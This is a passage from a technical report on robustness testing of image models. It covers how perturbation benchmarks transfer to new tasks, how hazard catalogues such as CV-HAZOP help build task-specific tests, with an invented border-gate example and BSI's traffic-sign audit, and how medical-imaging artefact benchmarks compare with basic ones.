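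Robustness on ImageNet also adds little to plain ImageNet accuracy as a predictor of accuracy on other tasks. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared 39 image classifiers on 19 new classification tasks. Average robustness correlated with accuracy on the new tasks at 0.73. After they subtracted each model's plain ImageNet accuracy from its robustness, the correlation fell to 0.12.

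### Predicting several tasks from one backbone

A foundation model is a large network, trained on a huge collection of images, that other developers build on. It turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that a small head can use to name the object or estimate distances. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far perturbations move this embedding and whether the movement predicts the heads' errors.

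For an image $x$, let $f(P(x,k))$ be the embedding after perturbation $P$ at strength $k$. Their main measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings for all strengths, including the original image:

$$R(x) = \min_{c}\ \max_{k}\ \lVert f(P(x,k)) - c \rVert_2$$

Here $c$ is the centre of the ball. Every embedding has length 1, so the radius is between 0 and 1, and it is 0 when no strength changes the embedding. Adding strengths never makes the ball smaller. Like the robustness score of Berghoff and colleagues, the radius is a worst-case measure for each image, but it needs no labels.

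Liu and colleagues applied nine of the ImageNet-C perturbations, each at five evenly spaced strengths, to six models from two families. OpenAI trained the CLIP models on 400 million images with captions, and Meta trained the DINO v2 models on 142 million images without labels. The largest DINO v2 model served as a frozen backbone for two classifiers, one for ImageNet and one for Food101, a set of food photographs, and for a model that estimates depth in indoor scenes. Without damage, the classifiers were 86.6% and 94.1% accurate and the depth model had a root mean squared error of 0.35. The perturbations made them worse by these amounts:

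| Perturbation | ImageNet accuracy lost (points) | Food101 accuracy lost (points) | Rise in depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 3.0 | 9.1 | 0.12 |
| Defocus blur | 4.4 | 7.1 | 0.04 |
| Glass blur | 3.7 | 6.8 | 0.03 |
| Elastic | 1.6 | 4.5 | 0.03 |
| Fog | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.03 |
| JPEG compression | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.02 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.9 | 4.4 | 0.02 |
| Brightness | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.01 |
| Contrast | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.00 |

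The radius predicted these losses well. Across the nine perturbations, its correlation with lost accuracy was 0.89 on ImageNet and 0.93 on Food101. For the depth model, frost produced the largest radius and the largest rise in error. When Liu and colleagues sorted the depth images into four groups by radius, the error rose roughly in a straight line from group to group. They also fitted a line on half of the images, and it closely predicted the errors on the other half.

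One task's results predicted another's less reliably. From the figures in the table, the correlation between the rise in depth error and the accuracy lost is about 0.84 for Food101 but only 0.5 for ImageNet. Frost causes much of the mismatch. It ranks third on ImageNet, behind two blurs, but raises the depth error three times as much as anything else does. The radius works better because Liu and colleagues measured it on the new task's own images. A tester with a frozen backbone and a pile of unlabelled pictures from the new site could use it to decide which tests to run first. (Frost would probably not be among them for an indoor camera, because the cause can't occur.)

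Liu and colleagues tested only mild perturbations, so the straight-line relationship may not hold at higher levels. Their strongest noise had a standard deviation of 0.10 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 (a PSNR of about 20 dB), which is only a little stronger than level 1 of the ImageNet-C noise on COCO. They also used only one backbone for each task, so although they showed that the radius predicts which perturbations and images will cause problems, they did not test whether it predicts which of two backbones will do better.

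A small radius isn't enough by itself either. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model to give compressed images the same embeddings as the originals. When they trained only for this stability, the radius fell to 0.01 and classification accuracy fell to 0.16%. The embeddings barely moved, but they no longer contained much information about the image. When they also trained the model to keep the embeddings of undamaged images close to what they were before fine-tuning, accuracy stayed near 68%.

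### Do the two findings conflict?

Yamada and Otani found that robustness can disappear when a model is moved to a new task, while Liu and colleagues could predict the results of several tasks from one backbone. The findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues kept the backbone frozen in those tests. Yamada and Otani also found that robustness largely carried over with frozen backbones, and that it was lost when they changed the backbone's weights.

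A further experiment by Yamada and Otani supports this explanation. They fine-tuned the same hardened backbone with different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. Models fine-tuned with smaller rates lost a smaller percentage of their performance under perturbation, although they also scored lower without perturbation. The thermal camera study by Medeiros and colleagues also supports this explanation, since the detector with only its final layers retrained was more robust on average than the fully retrained one.

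A tester should ask the developer whether the backbone has been fine-tuned. If it hasn't, published robustness results for that backbone are useful evidence about the new model. If it has, those results describe a different network. The tester can measure the radius again on the fine-tuned backbone, but none of these studies checked how well it predicts errors there.

### When a pass reflects training

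A model may pass a blur test because it handles poor images well in general or because it saw a lot of blur in training, and the score is the same either way. Drenkow and colleagues define robustness in terms of rare conditions. Under that definition, a test on a perturbation used in training measures how well the model learned that perturbation and is weak evidence of robustness.

Training the ANT network on noise, for example, cut its segmentation loss under noise from 49.0% to 17.8% but barely changed its loss under the weather tests (25.6% against 25.7%). ANT would have looked like a great advance if tested only on noise and useless if tested only on weather. DeepAug+ improved more evenly but also gained most on noise, as Laugros and colleagues found for a related network.

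For this reason, Michaelis and colleagues kept the ImageNet-C rule against training on the 15 perturbations. The rule helps, but it can't fully remove the overlap. Laugros and colleagues measured overlap between blurs, so a developer who trains on Gaussian blur, one of the four extra perturbations for tuning, partly prepares the model for defocus and motion blur without breaking the rule as most people would read it.

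The rule is nearly impossible to enforce for models trained on pictures from the web, because nobody can easily remove the blurred and compressed photographs from hundreds of millions of images. The doubt that led Li and colleagues to build LAION-C therefore applies to the foundation models too. DINO v2 lost only 2.0 points on ImageNet under JPEG compression, and CLIP lost 3.3. Both may have been trained on many compressed images, so the experiment can't show whether these small losses reflect familiarity with compression or general robustness.

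How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. If the finished system will receive compressed video, it doesn't matter why the detector copes with compression, provided that the test matches the real compression. A pass is then good evidence about compression but poor evidence about conditions that the battery leaves out, and no battery covers everything. Testers can get the list of alterations used in training and report two averages, one for perturbations related to that list and one for the rest. A large gap suggests that the model learned to handle particular kinds of damage. No such list exists for a web-trained model, but testers can use results from a few tests as strange as those in LAION-C in place of the second average, even though nothing like them will happen on a road.

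### The first part of the conjecture

Berghoff and colleagues were largely right that basic tests transfer easily, at least for noise, blur, lighting, compression and simple weather effects. One repaired software package applied the ImageNet-C perturbations to images of any size, and the scores separate good models from bad ones. Agnihotri and colleagues report that the average over the 15 tests tracks segmentation performance in real bad weather, although some individual tests track it poorly.

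However, none of the large benchmarks discussed here includes rotation, shifting, scaling or flipping, which were all in the traffic sign battery. These tests move the boxes and masks, so they are the hardest of the basic tests to transfer. Yamada and Otani switched off the geometric part of PRIME during fine-tuning to avoid disturbing the annotations. The claim that these tests transfer "easily" is still a guess, and the trouble with rotated boxes suggests that it is too optimistic.

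The benchmarks also report averages, or the worst average, rather than the share of objects the model still gets right at every strength. A tester who wants that share for a detector will find very few published values for comparison. Old results usually don't carry over even when a basic test does so easily, so the tester still has to run the test on the new model.

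## Finding and building the tests a new task needs

The noise, blur and fog tests that carried over to detectors came from a ready-made list. No such list exists for a particular camera in a particular place, so the tester has to list what can go wrong there and build a test for each entry.

### Describing the operating conditions

Finding and building the tests starts with a written description of where and how people will use the system. In *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) describe the audit method of the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA, which requires a precise statistical definition of the application domain. They list inadequate definitions among the common pitfalls they have seen in practice. A statistical definition states which conditions can occur and how often, so "a third of travellers wear glasses" is better than "some travellers wear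 glasses".

The description also determines which inputs the model has to handle. *WildDash* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2018) is a set of difficult road scenes for segmentation models. Its task definition covers traffic scenes seen from the front of a vehicle, roughly from the driver's position, with the camera outside or behind the windscreen. The model should therefore be tested on windscreen reflections and should refuse out-of-scope images, such as a picture of an aquarium.

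An invented example is an automated border gate in an airport. A traveller lays a passport on a reader and stands on a marked spot about a metre from a fixed camera. The system compares the live picture with the photograph on the passport's chip, which may be ten years old. It then opens the gate or sends the traveller to an officer. There are lamps on both sides of the gate and a glass wall to the west, and the hall is open day and night.

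### A catalogue of what can go wrong

Most people who read that description would think of sun through the glass wall, but fewer would think of a flickering lamp. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) makes such omissions less likely. In this method, which comes from the chemical industry, engineers take each quantity in a plant and ask what would happen if there were more of it, less of it or none. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP* (2015), applied it to computer vision at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology. They worked in five steps:

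1. Model the system as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets objects and reaches the observer (the camera), which passes an image to the algorithm.
2. Split the model into locations. There are seven, because the group treats interactions between objects separately and divides the camera into optics and electronics.
3. List the parameters that describe each location. For the medium, these include transparency and particles.
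4. Choose guide words. Seven are standard, among them "no", "more", "less" and "part of", and ten concern space or time, such as "faster".
5. Combine every guide word with every parameter, and write down what the combination could mean and what harm it could do.

These are some of the results:

| Location | Parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | intensity | more | lamp stronger than expected | overexposed objects |
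| Medium | transparency | less | air thicker than expected | fog or haze |
| Object | reflectance | as well as | surface both shiny and dull | glare |
| Observer | position | faster | camera moves too fast | motion blur |
| Observer | exposure | less | exposure shorter than expected | lost detail in dark areas |

Pairing 52 parameters with 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. Some made no sense and others had several meanings, and the final list has 947 entries. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, this took nine experts a year. The list is free to use, so a tester only has to pick from it.

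Later versions are longer. Hu and colleagues, who set test limits by human performance, counted 1,470 entries in theirs. But their annotated copy, the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, has far fewer different hazards than rows, because a cause with several consequences often takes up several rows, and some rows contain only "MISSING" or a reference to another row.

### Picking the relevant entries

*CV-HAZOP* applied the list to stereo vision, which estimates distances using two side-by-side cameras. Six experts judged 552 of the 947 entries irrelevant and 289 relevant, and could not decide on the other 106 from the test images alone.

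The entries were worded so generically that two people could read the same one differently. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, therefore rewrote each relevant entry as a description of what a test image has to show, and merged the duplicates. They began with about 750 entries, which excluded most of those about changes over time. A first pass left 350, and the rewriting left 117. For example, "less transparency of the medium" became fog or haze that reduces visibility depending on the distance from the camera. The fog in ImageNet-C would not fit that description, because the software does not account for distance.

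They then searched popular stereo datasets for all 117 hazards and found 48. The missing ones included dried mud on one lens, a cracked lens and a cloud of pollen, all of which could easily happen to a car.

Some evidence suggests that the list helps people find real difficulties. In the 2015 study, experts outlined the image areas that matched an entry, and six stereo algorithms made between 1.05 and 2.23 times as many errors there as in the whole image. But Zendel and colleagues did not compare these results with those of experts working without the list, so the experts' own skill may explain part of the result.

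Hu and colleagues checked which ready-made perturbations match an entry in the list. They first removed entries that no change to a single image can represent, which left 954. Of 50 perturbations from ImageNet-C and a popular image-alteration library, 45 matched at least one entry. This shows that most ready-made perturbations have a plausible cause, but it doesn't measure how much of the catalogue they cover. Thirty-one of the 45 could vary smoothly in strength, and keeping only one perturbation per entry left eight. Existing software therefore seems to cover a small part of the catalogue, often with several perturbations for the same entry.

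### From a traffic sign to a face

Berghoff and colleagues named border control as a place where the operator can standardise the conditions. For the invented gate, this is what happens to the conditions of the traffic sign battery:

| On the road | At the gate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, snow, fog | the gate is indoors | vanishes |
| Darkness | lamps are always on | vanishes unless a lamp fails |
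| Camera moves with the car | camera is fixed, but travellers may move | remains, weaker |
| Dirt on the lens | dust and fingerprints | remains |
| Sun falls unevenly on the sign | low sun through the glass wall, or one failed lamp | remains, in a new form |
| Sticker on the sign | glasses, hair or a scarf cover part of the face | needs a new test |
| – | face has aged since the passport photograph | new |
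| – | turned head, closed eyes, open mouth | new |
| – | somebody holds up a picture of another person | new |

Working indoors removes much of what makes traffic signs difficult to recognize. But the model now compares two pictures, and the gate's operator doesn't control the passport photo, which someone else took years ago with a different camera.

**Uneven brightness.** The traffic sign test lightened some parts of the image and darkened others. The catalogue's entries on light sources help to replace this with specific events:

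| Entry | At the gate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the expected lighting is missing | lamp on one side fails | one side of the face gets less light |
| Light source is in front of the camera | sunlit glass behind the traveller | bright background, dark face |
| Two sources have different colours | daylight from one side, lamplight from the other | each cheek has a different tint |
| Light varies periodically and the camera is not synchronised with it | lamp flickers | pictures from different moments of the cycle |

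A tester can set the range for the failed lamp by switching it off and holding a light meter to each cheek. Suppose one cheek gets a quarter of the light of the other. Simulating this means multiplying the pixel values on that side by about 0.53, because ordinary image files don't store values in proportion to light. With the usual encoding, a quarter of the light gives about 53% of the pixel value ($0.25^{1/2.2} \approx 0.53$). Multiplying by 0.25 would simulate a cheek with only about 5% of the light, making the test far too hard.

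Even with the right values, a smooth change from light to dark suits a flat sign better than a face, because a lamp to one side makes the nose cast a shadow and darkens an eye socket. The tester can use the smooth change to check whether the model is sensitive to side light at all, but needs the shape of the face for a more exact test.

On a traffic sign, the software searched many positions, sizes and angles for a sticker that caused an error. A similar search on a face would mostly find unrealistic cases, such as a dark patch floating over one eye, because real glasses sit in nearly the same place on everybody. The new test should therefore vary the frame, tint and glare, and move the glasses only the few millimetres they slip down a nose.

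The correct answer is also more complicated than for a sign. Ordinary glasses should not change the decision, whether or not the two pictures show the same person. If a scarf covers everything below the eyes, the system should prompt the traveller to remove it.

The sticker test therefore needs replacing, though Berghoff and colleagues expected an "adjustment". Only the idea of covering part of the object carries over.

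A tester should also compare the finished list with what experts in the field already check. Face recognition has an international standard for image quality, ISO/IEC 29794-5. University of Reading's *Why Your Passport Photo Matters More Than You Think* lists measures from this standard, including sharpness, even lighting, compression, head pose, expression, open eyes and a closed mouth. The last four depend on what the traveller does. They would fit under "object" in the catalogue, but a tester thinking about lamps and lenses could easily miss them.

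### When the right answer is to refuse

The scarf is a negative test, in which the system should report that it can't use the input. Software testers also write positive tests, which should cause no trouble, and border cases, which are difficult but should still produce a meaningful output. At the gate, glare on one lens of someone's glasses would be a border case.

The first version of WildDash had 15 negative images among 156. Some were street scenes turned upside down or with inverted colours, some showed only noise, and others had nothing to do with driving, such as a close-up of an anthill. A good model marks their pixels as "void". Murschitz (2018) writes in *Testing Robustness of Computer Vision Systems* that a bad model is likely to "hallucinate" events.

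These images are hard to score because a model may give a sensible answer to an input outside its task. For each pixel of the upside-down street, the WildDash benchmark accepts either "void" or the normal label for what the pixel shows.

Zendel and colleagues trained three segmentation models and scored them on both kinds of image:

| Training data | Ordinary difficult scenes (mIoU) | Negative tests (mIoU) |
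|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, about 3,000 images | 15.4 | 7.2 |
| Mapillary Vistas, about as many images | 27.4 | 12.9 |
| Mapillary Vistas, 18,000 images | 29.8 | 27.4 |

The extra Mapillary images, from streets around the world, barely improved the score on ordinary scenes but doubled it on the negative tests. The doubling may be partly luck, since there were only 15 negative images, but it suggests that results on ordinary scenes are a poor guide to whether a model refuses when it should.

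A model that labels everything "void" would pass every negative test. WildDash penalizes this by counting "void" as an error in its ordinary tests. Negative images now make up 18.6% of the benchmark, and developers may not pick them out by hand for special treatment.

The gate's tester should also report both the share of unusable pictures that the system refuses and the share of usable ones that it refuses at the same setting. Suppose a strict setting refuses 97% of the unusable pictures and 6% of the usable ones, while a looser setting refuses 80% and 1%. With 10,000 usable pictures a day, the strict setting sends 600 travellers to an officer unnecessarily, and the looser one sends 100.

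Software for such refusals already exists. BSI's *Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ)* describes a tool the agency is developing to assess facial images. The tool follows the ISO standard, which combines 27 factors into one quality score. The standard applies to live pictures at automated gates, according to Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool*. Christoph Busch's *Face Image Quality Assessment* points out that the individual measurements can show the traveller or the attendant what to correct.

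The score runs from 0 to 100. The *OFIQ FAQ* from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large border databases, leaves the rejection threshold to each application. It also acknowledges that the tool's measures of under- and overexposure vary with skin colour. A gate that relied on them might refuse some groups of travellers more often, so the tester should report refusals separately by skin colour. New exposure measures are due in the tool's second version.

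### Five ways to build a test

Once the list is ready, the tester has to produce the images. The cost estimates here are rough and assume that the original pictures already exist:

| Method | Example | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter pixels | darken one side of a face | hours of programming | ignores shape and distance |
| Use scene depth | thicken fog with distance | days, plus a depth map for each image | halos where the depth map is wrong |
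| Simulate the sensor | smaller lens opening | days, plus the camera's specifications | original camera's faults remain in the picture |
| Generate with a model | add glasses to a face | little per image, much for checking | changes something that should have stayed the same |
| Stage physically | switch off a lamp in front of volunteers | days or weeks of people's time | few people and few variations |

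For fog, depth enters through a simple formula. If an object at distance $d$ has brightness $J$ in clear air, and the fog has brightness $A$ and density $\beta$, the camera records

$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\left(1 - e^{-\beta d}\right)$$

At a fog density of 0.03 per metre, a car 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 5%. Fog of uniform strength can match either car but not both. The depth map is the weak point, because if it places the edge of a pedestrian at the distance of the wall behind, the software will draw a foggy outline around a clear figure. Depth also helps at the gate, where a three-dimensional model of the face shows where side light will cast shadows.

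Simulating the sensor means changing the camera's physical properties and calculating the resulting picture. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* explains how the Natural Robustness Toolkit does this for focal length, aperture, pixel size and the sensor's efficiency at turning light into a signal. Unlike separate blur and noise tests, simulation can show when a single change reduces blur but increases noise. If a manufacturer halves the width of the lens opening, the sensor gets a quarter of the light and random noise doubles relative to the signal, but faces slightly in front of or behind the marked spot become sharper.

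The toolkit can't remove faults already in the original picture, though, so simulating a better lens won't restore detail that the first lens lost. NRTK also warns that the results are "indicative of potential sensitivity" rather than proof that a system will fail in use.

An image-generating model can simulate conditions that no simple formula describes, such as ten years of ageing, but it can also change the correct answer. If the older face no longer looks like the same person, a face matcher is right to reject it, but the test counts an error. Checking the pictures with another face matcher doesn't reliably solve this, because the two may share the same weakness. For ageing, pairs of real photographs taken years apart are safer, though harder to get.

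Another option is to render scenes from scratch. Zendel, Herzner and Murschitz describe VITRO, a tool that builds scenes from a model of the objects, lighting and cameras in one application. The correct answer is known because the software places every object, and the software can also render situations that would be dangerous to set up in real life. In one example, a household robot had to find a box at different distances and angles, and it succeeded at only a few angles. Somebody has to build the virtual objects first, and a perception model may process rendered surfaces differently from real ones.

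Physical staging avoids most of these errors, because the real camera records a real event. It suits the gate well, because switching off a lamp is easy and safe, but it would be a poor choice for fog on a motorway. Volunteers also differ from the travelling public, since twenty office workers will include few children or people over 80.

It makes sense to begin with the cheap methods and then stage only the conditions that seem to matter. NRTK recommends the same order for collecting real data. It also advises deciding beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, since a drop of two percentage points may be harmless for counting vehicles but serious for detecting threats.

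### BSI's trial audit

BSI began from requirements instead of hazards. Its 2022 project, *AIMobilityAuditPrep*, aimed to develop generic requirements, test methods and tools for AI in vehicles, and produced the 50 requirements that Alagarswamy and colleagues later published. BSI (2022) describes preparing practical tests for two mobility uses. The published trial covers one, a system that shows the driver the current traffic signs.

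Alagarswamy and colleagues compared ten possible uses by safety relevance, complexity, exposure to attacks, required resources and how far the results would apply elsewhere. They narrowed these to lane keeping, road user detection and traffic signs, then chose traffic signs because that task was the simplest and needed the fewest resources, even though its safety relevance was low. That choice is sensible for a first attempt, but it means the trial provides little evidence about harder tasks.

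For each requirement, the auditor chooses the missing parameters and justifies them, describes the procedure, and gives a verdict of pass or fail. The group tried this on three requirements, one of them in two versions. The first row is the heavy-rain test from von Twickel's slides:

| Requirement | How they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | accuracy above 90% in simulated heavy rain | about 79%, fail |
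| The same | accuracy above 90% under a digital attack on the pixels | about 21%, fail |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | check of documents, code and data | pass |
| The model's decisions have an explanation | heat maps for 60 images of each sign | pass |

The network failed on artificial rain after training without any altered images, whereas the models in the 2021 study had at least trained on rotations and colour changes. The network also failed against an attack with a budget of 0.3. If that refers to the usual scale from 0 to 1, it is about ten times the strength that made nearly all segmentation models fail.

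The last pass is weaker evidence than the auditors took it to be. They concluded that the network was using the sign because the heat maps showed that it relied mostly on the centre of the picture. But pictures in the German benchmark are cropped around the sign, so a network that relied on the centre for any reason would pass. Photographs with the sign off to one side would make a better test.

The generic requirement also leaves the auditor to decide what the worst case is, which is the hardest decision. Alagarswamy and colleagues chose heavy rain because it is common in Germany, and they present both the rain and the 90% limit as examples that experts would have to justify in a real audit. Experts would also have to judge whether the artificial raindrops are realistic. A hazard catalogue could supply other candidates for the worst case, such as low sun or a dirty lens, before the auditor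 chooses one.

BSI sees the project as a first step toward a technical guideline. B2B Cyber Security reports that a follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, is meant to develop concrete test criteria.

### Turning failures into new tests

The first list will have gaps. Zendel and colleagues planned from the start to extend CV-HAZOP with lessons from testing and from systems already in use.

At the gate, the officers' records might show that the system wrongly turns away twice as many travellers between four and six in the afternoon. The tester looks at these travellers' pictures and notices that many faces are lit from below, because low sun is coming through the glass wall and reflecting off the polished floor. The catalogue has an entry for mirrors that act as additional light sources, but the tester had crossed it out because the hall has no mirrors. The tester now puts the entry back on the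 list with a new description and includes light from below in the next round of tests.

Labels for the hazards in each image make such patterns easier to find. In WildDash, the group sorted hazards into ten clusters, such as blur, underexposure and windscreen, because an image often doesn't reveal the exact cause. They rated the severity of each in every picture as none, low or high. From a model's scores on the three subsets, they calculate the hazard's impact:

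$$r = 1 - \frac{\min(mIoU_{low},\ mIoU_{high})}{\max(mIoU_{none},\ mIoU_{low})}$$

For the model with the most training data, the impact ranged from 0.03 to 0.47, where 0.47 means the score fell by nearly half.

These values are useful leads, but they come from comparing different pictures. For two of the ten clusters, the model scored higher on severely affected images than on unaffected ones, probably because those scenes were easier in other ways. The afternoon failures at the gate could also be due to something other than the light, such as a flight with many elderly passengers that lands at four. The tester can check by photographing the same volunteers at that hour with the blinds open and then closed.

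## Whether task-specific tests find what basic tests miss

Building new tests can take weeks, so a tester needs to know whether they expose weaknesses that the ready-made ones don't. Medical imaging is a good field for checking this because several groups have run both kinds of test on the same models.

### How medical artefacts arise

An artefact is an image feature that comes from the equipment or procedure rather than the patient's anatomy. For example, a CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and software calculates a cross-section from the X-rays that get through. A metal hip blocks nearly all the X-rays along some paths, so the software has almost no information about those paths, and the resulting errors spread across the image as bright and dark streaks.

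Similar stripes appear when a hospital takes fewer views to reduce radiation. In *Perceive and Calibrate*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated these stripes to test vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Accuracy on closed-ended questions fell from 73.9% to 60.7% for Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 79.6% to 78.2% for GPT-5-Mini. The group ran no basic image tests, so it isn't clear whether ordinary noise would have lowered accuracy as much.

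In MRI, the coils that send and receive radio waves don't cover the body evenly, so the same tissue looks brighter in one place than in another. Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, imitate this uneven field by multiplying the brightness at each point by

$$B = 1 - \lambda\,(x^2 + y^2 + z^2)$$

where $x$, $y$ and $z$ are distances from the centre as shares of the image's size. With $\lambda = 1$, the corners keep a quarter of their brightness. This is close to the adaptive brightness test from the traffic sign study.

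Ghosting has no such counterpart in road images. An MRI scanner measures how much of each possible stripe pattern the body contains, rather than recording pixels, and software adds the stripes up into a picture. If something moves rhythmically during the scan, some of these measurements become inconsistent with the others, and faint copies of the body appear beside it in the picture. Mielcarz and colleagues weaken every third line of measurements, which produces two copies of the head, one on each side, shifted by a third of the image's width. At their strongest setting, each copy is about 22% as bright as the main image.

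Ultrasound images are grainy because many tiny structures scatter the sound, and the echoes add up in some spots and cancel in others. This grain, called speckle, is usually strongest where the image is bright. In pathology, laboratories dye thin slices of tissue to make the cells visible, and the shade varies with the dye, the thickness of the slice and the scanner. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* points out that such differences are unrelated to the tissue itself, yet models can pick them up and perform worse.

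Research groups differ on which of these tests they count as medical. Speckle is a basic test in MedFM-Robust, the 2026 benchmark by Cui and colleagues, but *RobustMedSAM* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for ultrasound and a type of retinal scan. Cui and colleagues count stain variation as medical, although they simulate it by shifting colours, much as the traffic sign study did in its hue test. The number of tests of each kind therefore depends partly on how a group classifies them.

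### Nine of the worst 15

MedFM-Robust has 12 basic perturbations: three kinds of noise, two blurs, brightness, contrast, JPEG compression, pixelation, rotation, scaling and shifting. It also has 28 medical perturbations, which cover eight types of imaging. Cui and colleagues tested two segmentation models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, each fine-tuned in several ways. They also tested five vision-language models on answering questions, writing captions and visual grounding (drawing a box around the thing a question asks about).

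For segmentation, nine of the 15 most damaging perturbations were medical. Light reflections and movement during a retinal scan did the most harm. Cui and colleagues call the medical perturbations "disproportionately harmful" on their project page.

Whether nine is disproportionate depends on how many medical tests were in the running. In the full set of 40, 70% are medical, so a random 15 would include 10.5 of them on average, and nine would be slightly fewer than expected. But the segmentation experiments used only 19 perturbations, which means that the "top 15" leaves out just four. Cui and colleagues don't report how the 19 divide. Since nine medical and six basic tests made the list, the total number of medical tests must be between nine and 13:

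| Medical tests among the 19 | Expected in a random top 15 | Chance of nine or more |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.1 | 5% |
| 10 | 7.9 | 25% |
| 11 | 8.7 | 57% |
| 12 | 9.5 | 87% |
| 13 | 10.3 | 100% |

A result of nine is surprising only if all four missing tests were basic. If the group left out rotation, scaling and shifting, which is a guess, there would be nine basic and ten medical tests, and a result this high would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

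The ranking is also weaker because each medical test ran only on the type of image it belongs to, so the tests used different images. *RobustMedSAM* shows how misleading that can be. Li and colleagues tested SAM, a general segmentation model, on 12 perturbations and scored it with the Dice coefficient, an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. Poisson noise has the lowest score, 0.321, but it ran only on a set of microscope images, and SAM also scored 0.321 on those images without noise. Cui and colleagues rank tests by loss instead of by score, which removes part of the problem. A test that ran only on endoscopy images, the most fragile of their datasets, would still tend to rank too high.

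### The same models, dataset by dataset

A comparison within each dataset avoids this. These are the losses in overlap (IoU, in points out of 100) for the two models after full fine-tuning:

| Dataset | MedSAM, basic | MedSAM, medical | SAM-Med2D, basic | SAM-Med2D, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Brain tumours, MRI | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Optic disc | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
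| Optic cup | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Polyps, endoscopy | 4.6 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Average | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Medical perturbations harmed MedSAM more than basic ones did on three of the five datasets and less on two. The three include the optic disc and optic cup, parts of the eye that doctors measure for glaucoma. Both come from the same collection of images, so by collection the split is two to two. On average, the medical perturbations lowered MedSAM's score by half a point more than the basic ones did, but lowered SAM-Med2D's slightly less than the basic ones did.

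Cui and colleagues report results for 11 combinations of model and fine-tuning method on five datasets, which gives 55 comparisons. Medical perturbations did more harm than basic ones in 30 of them, including all 22 comparisons on glaucoma images but only 8 of the 33 on other images. Which kind does more harm seems to depend on the type of image and on which medical tests the group wrote for it.

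The fine-tuning method mattered more than the kind of test. Models lost 2.5 points on average after full fine-tuning and 4.8 after LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. This seems to conflict with the earlier results on detectors, where changing less of the backbone preserved more robustness. But MedSAM and SAM-Med2D may have had less robustness to lose than the detector backbones did.

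Basic tests lowered the vision-language models' scores the most. In visual grounding, MedGemma drew a correct box in 65.4% of cases on undamaged images and in 22.3% on damaged ones. Compression and Gaussian noise had the largest effects, lowering scores by 32.9 and 32.6 points. Both drops are smaller than MedGemma's overall loss of 43 points, presumably because they are averages that include models whose scores were already low. In question answering, two blurs had the largest effects, lowering scores by around 8 points each, while medical tests such as a wrong display setting had moderate effects.

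Captions barely changed under any perturbation. Cui and colleagues suggest that captions rely on the general content of an image, which survives damage to its details. Their metric, BLEU, may also understate errors, because it counts the short word sequences a caption shares with a reference text. If a caption places a tumour in the right lung instead of the left, only one word is wrong and the score drops little.

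### MedMNIST-C and the trouble with AlexNet

An older benchmark seems to point the other way. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, damaged 12 collections of small medical images and sorted the perturbations into five categories. They tested four classifiers and scored them as ImageNet-C does, dividing each model's errors by AlexNet's:

| Model | Digital | Noise | Blur | Colour | Task-specific |
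|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 177 | 110 | 123 | 148 | 95 |
| DenseNet-121 | 145 | 124 | 100 | 124 | 78 |
| VGG16 | 128 | 87 | 91 | 84 | 80 |
| ViT-B | 74 | 50 | 77 | 80 | 71 |

Di Salvo and colleagues write that the task-specific perturbations had the least impact on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B. The table doesn't support this for ViT-B, whose lowest score is for noise. The description does fit VGG16, which they don't mention here.

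The bigger problem is that these scores don't show which category harms a model most. AlexNet scores 100 in all five categories by definition, even if some harm it more than others. ResNet-50's scores mean that it made 1.77 times as many errors as AlexNet under digital damage and 0.95 times as many under task-specific damage. Suppose AlexNet gets 20% of images wrong under digital damage and 50% wrong under task-specific damage. ResNet-50 then gets about 35% and 48% wrong, so the category with the lower score does more harm. Dividing by AlexNet's errors is useful for comparing two models on the same test, which is what Hendrycks and Dietterich designed it for, but a tester needs the plain losses to compare two tests on the same model.

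Only three of the 12 collections have task-specific tests that belong to their type of image, such as air bubbles under a microscope slide or the black corners that a skin camera leaves. Four have no tests in the task-specific category. The other five have only gamma correction, which brightens or darkens the middle tones of a picture and would count as a basic test under most definitions. The University of Bamberg, where the group works, lists gamma correction under colour on its page about the dataset.

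In a more informative experiment from the same paper, Di Salvo and colleagues trained a small network on damaged images and measured how much this improved its score on damaged test images (the area under the ROC curve, where 100 is perfect). Training on all five categories of damage added 9.2 points. When they left each category out of training before testing on it, the gain was 4.0 points. Less than half of the benefit carried over to an unfamiliar kind of damage, so the categories appear to measure partly different weaknesses. However, the results don't separate the task-specific category from the rest.

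### A benchmark that avoids medical tests

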